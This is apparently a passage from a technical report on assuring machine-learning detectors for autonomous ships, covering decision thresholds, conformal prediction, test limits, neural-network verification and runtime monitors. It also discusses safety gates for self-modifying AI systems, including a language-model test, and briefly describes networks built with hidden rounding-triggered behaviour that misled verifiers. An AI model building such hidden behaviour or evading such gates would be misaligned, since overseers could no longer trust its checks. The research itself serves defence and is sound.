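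The cost ratio is difficult to estimate because it depends on how often a miss leads to a collision, and the officer may see a boat that the detector missed. Suppose a false alarm costs £10 in attention and lost time, a fatal collision costs £10 million, and one miss in 1,000 leads to such a collision. A miss then costs £10,000 on average, and the ratio is 1,000. If one miss in 100 leads to a collision, the ratio is 10,000 and the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. Few owners could estimate the fraction of misses that lead to a collision to within a factor of ten, so the threshold is uncertain by about the same factor.

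The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out. Of the minutes that the detector scores at 0.1 per cent, about one in 1,000 should be unsafe. Checking this takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 minutes with that score, a calibrated detector would have about ten unsafe ones, but chance could easily make it five or 15. If the probabilities are poor, the designer can instead try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest misclassification cost, a method that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls thresholding.

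In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) applied the cost rule to a camera detector for cars. The user chooses the cost ratio $\lambda$, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and the software keeps a detection if its probability of being real is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. On new images from the same collection as the training data, the probabilities were wrong by only 0.11 percentage points on average. In foggy images from another collection, however, detections scored near 9.1 per cent, the cut-off for a $\lambda$ of 10, were real 17 per cent of the time. In fog, the software was therefore discarding some detections it would have kept had the probabilities been accurate.

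Engineers use the same comparison for software that monitors another system. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) give the example of an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on it. A monitor estimates the risk and raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

### Fixing the missed-detection rate

An Administration may not want to put a price on a collision. Neyman-Pearson design, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, does not require one. The designer fixes the highest acceptable missed-detection rate and then minimises false alarms within that limit. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule compares how probable the data would be under each class:

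$$\text{warn if}\quad \frac{f_{\text{unsafe}}(x)}{f_{\text{safe}}(x)} > t$$

The designer sets $t$ so that only the permitted share of unsafe cases falls below it.

Nobody knows these two distributions for camera images. Designers therefore apply the idea to whatever score a trained detector produces, using a procedure from *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). They set the threshold using $n$ unsafe examples that played no part in training. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted miss rate and $\delta$ the accepted chance of exceeding it. The threshold may miss $r$ of the examples, where $r$ is the largest number for which

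$$\sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i} \le \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $r$ misses or fewer if the true miss rate were $\alpha$. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula in an equivalent form. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) states the guarantee that the true miss rate is at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

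With $\alpha$ at 1 per cent and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the detector may miss at most four of 1,000 unsafe examples, so its miss rate on the examples must be no more than 0.4 per cent to guarantee a rate of no more than 1 per cent in use. With 299 examples it may miss none, and with fewer the procedure finds no acceptable threshold. Only unsafe examples count towards these totals, so recording more uneventful time at sea would not help.

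As the threshold falls, missed detections decrease and false alarms increase. Engineers plot the possible combinations as a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. In a simple model, the scores of safe and unsafe cases follow two bell curves of equal width, $d$ standard deviations apart. If $M$ is the missed-detection rate, the lowest possible false-alarm rate is

$$F = 1 - \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(M) + d\bigr)$$

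where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, uses an equivalent formula. If $d$ is 4.65, a detector that misses 1 per cent of unsafe cases also gives false alarms in 1 per cent of safe ones. The table shows four settings of this detector when one minute in 1,000 is unsafe.

| Missed detections | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Cost ratio at which this setting is best |
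|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04% | 71% | 8 |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 35,000 |
| 0.01% | 17.5% | 0.6% | 650,000 |

The last column connects the two approaches. Each point on the curve minimises expected loss for some ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm, so an Administration that insists on 0.1 per cent is implicitly treating a miss as 35,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Neyman-Pearson design does not require the Administration to state this ratio, but it would be sensible to calculate it before fixing the rate.

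As long as some unsafe cases look exactly like safe ones, a classifier in this model can eliminate missed detections only by warning all the time. Avoiding this limit requires something other than a score, such as a proof that a particular case is safe.

### When hazards are rare

At the 1 per cent setting, only about 9 per cent of alarms are real. Take 100,000 minutes, of which 100 are unsafe. The detector warns in 99 of those. It also warns in 1 per cent of the 99,900 safe minutes, which is 999 false alarms. The share of real alarms is therefore

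$$\frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out that imminent car collisions are so rare that most warnings can be false even when the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

A threshold can be well chosen even when most of its alarms are false. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, this setting is the best on the curve. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.1 to 9 per cent, and silence lowers it to about 0.001 per cent. An officer would get two or three false alarms in a four-hour watch, which seems manageable. There would be about 14 at the 0.1 per cent setting and about 42 at the 0.01 per cent setting.

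However, the cost rule counts every false alarm as equally harmful, which alarm fatigue makes untrue. The gain from cutting missed detections from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent disappears if the additional false alarms lead the officer to ignore just one more real warning in 100. A designer should therefore measure how officers respond at the proposed alarm rate before choosing a stricter threshold.

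Overall accuracy is as poor a guide here as it was for the corrosion tool, since a broken detector that never warns would score 99.9 per cent. Tests with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases can also mislead, because 99 per cent of this detector's alarms would be real in such a test. The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the ship is. It is about two-thirds if one minute in 50 is unsafe, as in a busy strait, but only about 1 per cent if one minute in 10,000 is unsafe, as in the open ocean.

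The detector's probabilities need adjusting for the same reason. If the share of unsafe minutes is $\pi$ in the training data and $\pi'$ in service, and nothing else differs, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a model is trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe minutes, but only one minute in 1,000 is unsafe in operation, a score of 50 per cent corresponds to a probability of 0.1 per cent. That is almost exactly the warning threshold when a missed unsafe minute is treated as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who applied the 0.1 per cent threshold to uncorrected scores would get far too many alarms.

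### Declining to answer

A classifier can also leave a case to a person, and C. K. Chow analyzed when it should in a 1970 paper. If every error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of $c$, the classifier should decline when its most probable class has a probability below $1-c$. For a given share of declined cases, no other rule makes fewer errors. This guarantee assumes that the probabilities are exactly right.

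The same reasoning works when errors are not equally harmful. Suppose the detector can show a quiet prompt asking the officer to check a particular bearing, and that this does a fifth as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm and the officer always judges correctly after a prompt, prompting has the lowest expected harm whenever $p$ is between 0.02 and 80 per cent. The prompt would then replace nearly all full alarms.

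Officers make mistakes, however, which changes the result considerably. Suppose they overlook 4 per cent of real boats after a prompt but none after a full alarm. Measured in false alarms, the expected harm is now $0.2 + 0.04 \times 1{,}000\,p$ for a prompt and $1-p$ for a full alarm. The prompt does less harm only when $p$ is below about 2 per cent. Above that, the detector should sound the full alarm, even though most alarms near that level will be false. Designers who hand uncertain cases to a person therefore need to estimate how often that person gets them wrong.

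Selective classification describes the same choice without costs. The designer sets a cut-off, and the classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds it. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed how to choose the cut-off from held-out data so that selective risk stays below a set level with high probability. Their classifier of everyday images answered almost 60 per cent of cases. For those cases, they guaranteed with 99.9 per cent confidence that the correct label would be among its five best guesses at least 98 per cent of the time. The guarantee assumes that the held-out data and the new cases are independent samples from the same source.

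A warning system can have a low selective risk but a high missed-detection rate. Suppose a classifier answers 90,000 of the 100,000 minutes, including 40 of the 100 unsafe ones. It calls four of those 40 safe and makes no other errors. Its selective risk is 4/90,000, about 0.004 per cent, but it has missed one in ten of the unsafe minutes it answered. The officer has to find the other 60 unsafe minutes among the 10,000 it declined. An Administration should therefore ask for a separate guarantee on unsafe cases, and for the number of cases left to the crew.

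### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of classes for each case. For the small-boat detector, the set could be "safe", "unsafe" or both, and "both" amounts to declining. The method needs $n$ labelled calibration cases that were not used in training, and a score for how unusual each case looks for its true class, such as one minus the probability that the model gave that class. The designer

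1. chooses an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$;
2. sorts the calibration scores from lowest to highest;
3. takes the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ as the cut-off;
4. includes in each new set every class whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The set contains the true class with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ however good or bad the model is, but many of a poor model's sets will contain both classes. The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ positions among the $n$ calibration scores.

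The guarantee also holds only on average across all kinds of cases, not for each input, as *Inductive Conformal Prediction for Guaranteed Class-Label Coverage in Object Detection* explains. This can make it worthless for rare hazards. If one minute in 1,000 is unsafe, a prediction set that always contains only "safe" is correct 99.9 per cent of the time, so it meets a 99 per cent guarantee while missing every unsafe minute. To limit missed detections, the designer has to calibrate on unsafe cases alone.

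In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) present a monitor for test pilots, who fly risky manoeuvres in aircraft whose characteristics are partly unknown. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, compares the prediction with simulated safe and unsafe flights, and alerts the pilot to abort if it is too similar to the unsafe ones. They calibrated the monitor separately on ten datasets, each containing 50 simulated flights in which sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and tested it on 500 flights. The measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit.

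These results support the mathematics more than the alert. With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2 per cent, unless it alerts all the time. A quarter of a second is roughly how long a person takes to react to a simple signal, which leaves almost no time to recover the aircraft. The general method also failed to beat a simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration. Feldman and colleagues reply that many safety limits are too complex for such a score. That is a good reason to develop the general method, but they did not test it on a limit of that kind.

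A conformal guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that the designer might have collected. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a stronger guarantee that holds for all but a small share of calibration sets. The paper studies language models, but the difference matters just as much for a ship. With 99 unsafe examples, a designer can get an average miss rate of at most 1 per cent by setting the threshold at the lowest-scoring example. The probability that this threshold will miss more than 1 per cent of future unsafe cases is $0.99^{99}$, or about 37 per cent. The Neyman-Pearson procedure reduces this probability to 5 per cent, but it needs 299 examples. An Administration approves a single detector, so it should ask for the stronger guarantee.

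Conformal prediction can also put margins around measurements. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses it to enlarge the box that a landing camera's software draws around a runway, because later steps need the whole runway inside the box. The original detectors scored 97 and 98 per cent on a standard measure of precision, but very few of their boxes contained the whole runway. After enlargement with a target of 70 per cent, between 74 and 77 per cent of the boxes contained it, and the boxes grew by only 11 to 16 per cent in linear size. A 70 per cent target is reasonable for a demonstration, but a landing system would need a much higher one and therefore larger boxes.

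In *Enhancing Maritime Safety*, Jurkus, Venskus and colleagues (2025) drew 95 per cent conformal regions around the predicted positions of ships near the Danish island of Bornholm. Twenty models forecast each track from transponder data, and their average error grew from about 30 metres to 730 metres over 20 minutes. Most of the 8,984 evaluated tracks stayed inside the conformal regions throughout, but none stayed inside ordinary confidence intervals, which describe the uncertainty of an average and are too narrow for a single ship.

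The researchers then applied the regions to the fatal collision between the cargo ships *Scot Carrier* and *Karin Hoej* in December 2021. Using a forecast from about three minutes before impact, they calculated a "collision risk score" of 39.6 per cent, which is the area shared by the two ships' regions divided by the total area the regions cover. They present this score as a probability, but two ships with identical regions 700 metres in radius would score 100 per cent even though they could easily pass several hundred metres apart. The score therefore cannot serve as $p$ in the cost rule.

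The study also gives little evidence that the score would have helped. A conventional closest-approach calculation, using positions from 36 minutes before the collision, already predicted that the ships would pass within about half a mile of each other in 35 minutes. One accident cannot show how often ships that pass safely would get an equally high score. The conformal regions look more useful, because an officer could see from them how uncertain a forecast is.

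### Voyages to new waters

Suppose the owner calibrates the small-boat detector during a summer in Norwegian fjords and then sends the ship to the South China Sea. The boats there have different shapes, some of them fish under bright lights, and the haze is different. These encounters are not exchangeable with the calibration data, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though the calculated threshold and the stated guarantee stay the same.

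The possible damage is easy to calculate. If a share $q$ of unsafe encounters belongs to a kind that the calibration data did not contain, the detector could miss all of them, and the overall miss rate could be as high as

$$(1-q)\,\alpha + q$$

If the guaranteed error rate is 1 per cent and only 5 per cent of encounters are of a new kind, the actual error rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. A more general formula uses the statistical distance between old and new data, but as Taylor and colleagues point out, nobody knows that distance in practice.

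They set detection thresholds for a road vehicle's camera to miss at most 20 per cent of objects. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. In another image dataset, a single threshold for all weather missed about 25 per cent in fog.

Recalibrating separately for each condition brought the miss rate back within the limit, but at night it produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. The detector never proposed 11 to 18 per cent of objects at any threshold, so no recalibration could have met a 5 per cent limit. Recalibrating by condition also requires the car to identify the current condition, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog. Taylor and colleagues plan to combine these limits with their cost rule but have not yet tested the combination.

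A ship can have a similar problem in familiar waters. Suppose 5 per cent of encounters happen in fog, and the detector misses 15 per cent of boats in fog and about 0.26 per cent in other conditions. The average miss rate is 1 per cent, as guaranteed. But fog can last all night, and an officer on that watch has a detector that misses 15 per cent of boats. An Administration could ask for a separate guarantee for each important condition in the operating envelope, but this would multiply the number of unsafe examples needed.

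Collecting those 299 examples in normal service would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months of continuous operation, if one minute in 1,000 is unsafe and each unsafe minute counts as a separate encounter. The owner could stage encounters with hired boats much faster, but would again have to assume that the examples resemble real encounters.

### What testing can establish

The same arithmetic limits what any test can show. If the true failure rate is $p$ per trial, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

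$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A tester needs about three million failure-free hours to support a claim of one failure per million hours. With continuous operation, that would take one ship 342 years, or 100 ships nearly three and a half years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Even these figures assume that the trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, and that the system does not change. A hundred ships with the same camera on the same route provide less information than their total hours suggest. If the supplier retrains the model after two years, the earlier hours come from a different detector. Simulation can cover millions of hours quickly, but the resulting bound applies only to performance in the simulator.

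For decision support, an engineer can make the problem more manageable by dividing it into stages. Suppose a dangerous encounter arises once every 100 hours, the detector misses 1 per cent of them, the officer overlooks 4 per cent of the boats that the detector misses, and a quarter of the boats that both miss end in a collision. The rate of such collisions is

$$\frac{1}{100} \times 0.01 \times 0.04 \times 0.25 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\ \text{per hour}$$

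Testers could check the detector's figure with a few hundred encounters and the officer's in a simulator, instead of spending three million hours at sea. But they have to measure the officer's 4 per cent on encounters that the detector missed, because the two may miss the same boats. If the officer missed every boat that the detector missed, the collision rate would be 25 times as high.

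## Proofs about classifiers, and their limits

Testing can put an upper limit on a detector's likely failure rate, but it cannot show which untested inputs would make it fail. For some neural networks, engineers can prove that no input in a stated region, tested or not, leads to a bad output.

### What a proof establishes

Let $f$ be the network, $X$ the region of inputs and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs. The property to prove is

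$$\forall x \in X:\quad f(x) \in Y$$

A verification tool searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. It may find one, show that none exists, or run out of time. A tool is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property is true, and complete if it can prove every true property given enough time. Soundness matters more for safety, because an inconclusive result means some extra work for the developer, while a false proof could put a dangerous network into service.

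Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For example, suppose a network with one input and two such units has the output $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, which must never exceed 2 when $x$ is between −1 and 2. The first unit gives at most 2 and the second at most 1, so adding these limits shows only that the output is at most 3. A verification tool therefore splits the problem at zero. When $x$ is zero or more, the second unit gives zero and the output is at most 2. When $x$ is negative, the first unit gives zero and the output is at most 1, so the property holds in both cases.

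Calculating bounds is quick, but each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could in principle need $2^{300}$ cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network, and progress has come from avoiding most of the splits.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes.

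Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

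Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. A network also gives advice for all the situations between the simulated ones, and some of that advice could be wrong.

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The property applies when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, and both aircraft are flying at more than 950 feet per second.

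To check this, Reluplex searches the region for a counterexample, an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Each unit gets two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and their values may temporarily not match. The tool repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on each variable as it goes. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, so the property holds.

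| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score in the same situation | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Never "clear of conflict" when an aircraft close ahead is approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
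| Never "clear of conflict" when an aircraft close ahead is moving away but slower | 42 | Proved for all |
| Never a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out |
| After "weak left" with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

Reluplex also proved the other four properties, each for a single network. One of those proofs took 50 hours.

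The counterexample for the last property in the table showed that the network's output differed from the original lookup table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining the network. The 35 counterexamples for the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The fault was in the property, which engineers had written without allowing for this bias.

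### What the tools can handle now

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

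The ACAS Xu problems are now routine. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. They also settled the strong-turn property, which Reluplex could not.

The tools can also handle much larger networks if the region is small. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It also proved 66 of 72 properties of a simplified object detector that used images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Each of these properties stated that the detector still finds an object after any small change to the image. For a set of networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the best tool found counterexamples for 36.

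A tool's answers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect or without a valid counterexample, although one tool with a faulty reporting step accounted for most of these. False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, because anyone can run a counterexample through the network, but the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool refutes it. On 200 problems about small vision transformers, one tool claimed proofs for all 200 and the next best claimed 123. The organisers have no independent way to confirm the other 77. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, and an approving body would be wise to ask for the same.

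### Why a proved network can still give bad advice

The properties may leave out what matters most, which is whether the advice prevents a collision. In the head-on example, the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet apart, so if they are at the same height they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. The property is worth proving, because a network that violated it would be badly wrong, but a network could satisfy it and still give its first warning too late. Katz and colleagues did not prove that aircraft following the advice avoid each other. That would also require a model of how both aircraft move, and they suggest combining their method with earlier work that uses such models.

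Wrong sensor input is another gap. The five numbers come from measurements, and the proof applies to the measured values. If the other aircraft is dead ahead but the sensor places it 6 degrees to the right, the input lies outside the region and the proof no longer covers it. Engineers can allow for this by enlarging the region. If $E$ is the set of possible sensor errors, they prove

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall e \in E:\quad f(x+e) \in Y$$

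This works for errors of a known maximum size, but an aircraft that the sensors miss altogether produces no input for the network to act on.

For cameras, the region is as hard to describe as the operational design domain. Engineers therefore usually prove local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same for all images sufficiently close to a particular one. If the network fails to detect a boat in the original image, a robustness proof would only show that it also fails in similar images. The regions can also be extremely small. One set of competition problems covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, while a camera on a ship's mast may swing through several metres. These proofs can expose a fragile detector, but they are weak evidence that it finds boats in general.

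Rounding can also make the installed network behave differently from the one that was verified. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In a common format, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's chip rounds, and its result can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and misled every verifier they tested.

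Those networks were deliberately built to be malicious. In an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts the scores only slightly, so it matters mainly when two pieces of advice have almost equal scores. Engineers can guard against this by proving that the right advice wins by a margin larger than any rounding difference on the installed hardware. They would have to recalculate that margin if the hardware changed. Verifiers also make rounding errors, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's safeguards against them did not guarantee soundness.

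### A gate for a system that changes itself

Unlike the fixed networks discussed so far, the system Scrivens considers repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. A classifier gate decides from a score, while a verifier gate accepts a change only after proving it safe.

Let $u_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$th change if it is unsafe, and $s_n$ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens asks for two things at once:

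$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} u_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} s_n = \infty$$

The first condition bounds the total risk, which leaves some chance that the system never accepts an unsafe change. The second requires the total benefit to be unlimited, so that the system keeps improving. A gate that rejects every change meets only the first condition, and one that accepts every change meets only the second.

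A classifier has trouble meeting both because safe and unsafe changes can look alike. Suppose no score is more than $K$ times as common among safe changes as among unsafe ones. Whatever scores the gate accepts, $s_n$ can then be at most $K u_n$, so a finite total risk means a finite total benefit. Real distributions may have no such maximum ratio. Under a weaker assumption about their overlap, a standard result called Hölder's inequality gives

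$$s_n \le C\,u_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

where $C$ depends on how much the distributions overlap. If the permitted risk shrinks as $1/n^2$ and $\beta$ is 2/3, the benefit shrinks at least as fast as $C/n^{4/3}$, which has a finite sum. Scrivens proves the same for every risk that shrinks as $1/n^p$ with $p$ above 1, provided that the overlap is great enough for a suitable $\beta$ to exist. A sound verifier avoids the problem because its $u_n$ is zero, while its $s_n$ can stay constant.

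The argument fails when the risk shrinks more slowly, for example as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, because this series still has a finite sum but raising each term to the power $\beta$ makes the sum infinite. With such a schedule, the best classifier meets both conditions if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. The theorem therefore does not rule out every classifier, although Scrivens regards such schedules as unimportant in practice.

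A second result covers any schedule over a fixed number of changes. In the bell-curve model, with the curves $d$ standard deviations apart, the largest total benefit from $N$ changes with a total risk budget $B$ is

$$U = N\,\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + d\bigr)$$

This is the trade-off from Neyman-Pearson design, with the risk spread evenly over the changes. With a million decisions, a total risk budget of 1 and a separation of 1 standard deviation, each decision may carry a risk of one in a million, which puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations below the mean. The separation reduces that distance to 3.75 for safe changes, so the gate accepts about 0.0087 per cent of them. If all the proposed changes are safe, the gate correctly accepts about 87. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a sound verifier.

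The figure of 500,000 assumes that the verifier can prove half of the safe changes safe, which the theorem does not guarantee. A verifier that could prove only one safe change in 11,500 would do no better than the classifier. The comparison therefore depends on how many useful changes the verifier can prove safe in practice, which varies between systems.

### The companion experiments

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifier gates on random changes to a 240-parameter controller that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. About 19 per cent of the changes were safe. None of the gates met both conditions. One accepted 42 per cent of safe changes but also 37 per cent of unsafe ones, and another soon rejected everything. A deep network that classified its training examples perfectly did little better on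 new ones. Five kinds of classifier also failed on each of three other simulated robots.

On those three other robots, the separation between safe and unsafe changes was below 0.1, so the two groups almost coincided and the classifiers had very little to work with. Scrivens therefore also tried artificial data with separations of up to 2, where the best classifier accepted 86 per cent of safe changes and 18.5 per cent of unsafe ones. This still counts as a failure, because any constant error rate above zero adds up to unlimited risk. Even a gate that made one mistake in a billion would fail in the same way, so the experiment adds little to the theorem.

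Scrivens's verifier starts from a controller already known to be safe in a fixed list of scenarios. If the robot always stays at least a distance $m$ from the obstacles, and a change of size 1 in the parameters moves its path by at most $L$, then every change smaller than

$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

is safe in those scenarios. In the main experiment, $m$ was 0.326 and $L$ was 44.57, so $r$ was about 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes, with no unsafe ones among them.

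The verifier achieved this success on changes that Scrivens had made about 30 times smaller than those in the classifier tests. A typical change in the classifier tests had a size of about 0.155, which is 21 times $r$, so the verifier would have rejected practically all of them. A gate that accepted everything would have scored just as well on the smaller changes, and Scrivens acknowledges in the theoretical paper that no gate is necessary when every proposed change is already safe. The experiments give good evidence that the verifier is sound on the cases tried, but they do not show that it outperforms classifiers on the same task.

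The value of $L$ in that experiment was also an estimate with a safety factor. Scrivens calculated provable values as well, for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters. For another controller with 240 parameters, the provable value reduced the permitted change to about a twelfth of what the estimate allowed. For the largest controller, it reduced the permitted change more than 700-fold.

In a test on a 7.6-billion-parameter language model, the verifier allowed a long series of small changes over 200 training steps, and Scrivens detected no safety violations. The guarantee again depended on estimated constants. A stricter check with 50 test prompts caught 20 violations that a simpler check had missed, so the definition of "safe" mattered as much as it did for ACAS Xu.

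### Twenty software updates on a ship

Scrivens's theory is about systems that modify themselves, which ordinary advisory software does not do, so the theorem does not show that the small-boat detector must eventually become unsafe or useless. The closest equivalent to Scrivens's gate is the decision whether to install an update.

Suppose the ship receives 20 updates during its service life, and the owner allows a total risk of 0.01. Each decision may then accept an unsafe update with a probability of 0.05 per cent. The same formula gives these results if all 20 updates are in fact safe:

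| Separation between safe and unsafe updates | Expected correct acceptances |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 15.2 |

With a separation of 1, the owner would probably never install an update, but with a separation of 4, the owner would install about three-quarters of them. The risk budget matters less, since making it ten times larger raises the figure for a separation of 1 only from 0.2 to about 1.2. For a ship with few updates, the most important factor is how well the acceptance test separates good updates from bad ones. The long-run limits that concern Scrivens hardly apply to such a ship.

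An owner can improve the test by averaging repeated trials, which is probably impractical for a system making a million changes. If the noise in the scores comes from chance variation between trials, averaging $k$ independent trials multiplies the separation by $\sqrt{k}$. Sixteen trials would raise it from 1 to 4, although sixteen encounters with the same hired boat would not count as independent.

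The permitted error rate of 0.05 per cent is much harder to confirm. To confirm it at 95 per cent confidence, the test would have to reject about 6,000 unsafe updates without a mistake. No supplier is likely to have so many, so the figure depends on the assumption that the bell curves remain accurate far into their tails. The formula also treats every acceptance as final, but an owner who can restore the previous version can limit the harm from a bad update that passes the test.

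## Runtime monitors: detecting when the model should not be trusted

Test results and proofs are valid only under the conditions they assume, so a ship needs a way to detect when those conditions no longer hold. In paragraph 8.3.2.2 of the MASS Code, IMO asks that an autonomous or remotely operated system be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets its operational design domain (ODD).

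Some conditions are easy to monitor because the monitor only compares a reading with a limit, and an engineer can verify that comparison completely. The Code gives maximum wind speed and wave height as examples of what an ODD may specify. If the limit is 30 knots of wind and the wind gauge is accurate to within 2 knots, an alarm set at 28 knots will catch every breach as long as the gauge works.

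Engineers usually train a second model to estimate whether the small-boat detector can handle a particular camera image, because no gauge measures this. The envelope check then becomes a classifier with its own missed detections and false alarms.

### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides runtime monitors into three kinds. The table gives each a plain name, with the paper's term in brackets.

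| Monitor | What sets it off | Example on the cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| Condition monitor (ODD) | A stated operating condition no longer holds | The visibility sensor reads less than three miles |
| Unfamiliarity monitor (out-of-distribution) | The input is unlike the training data | Sea ice appears, and no training image contained any |
| Error monitor (out-of-model-scope) | The model's internal values or output suggest a mistake | The box around a boat appears and disappears from one frame to the next |

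Condition monitors mostly apply fixed rules to sensor readings, so engineers can verify and certify them. Unfamiliarity monitors and error monitors usually learn what is normal from data. An unfamiliarity monitor examines only the input, so it can reject an image before the detector processes it, while an error monitor can work only after the detector has at least partly processed the image.

Many researchers call methods that read a model's internal values "out-of-distribution" monitors. Dario and colleagues class these methods as error monitors, because an odd internal value could come from a strange image or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

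### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

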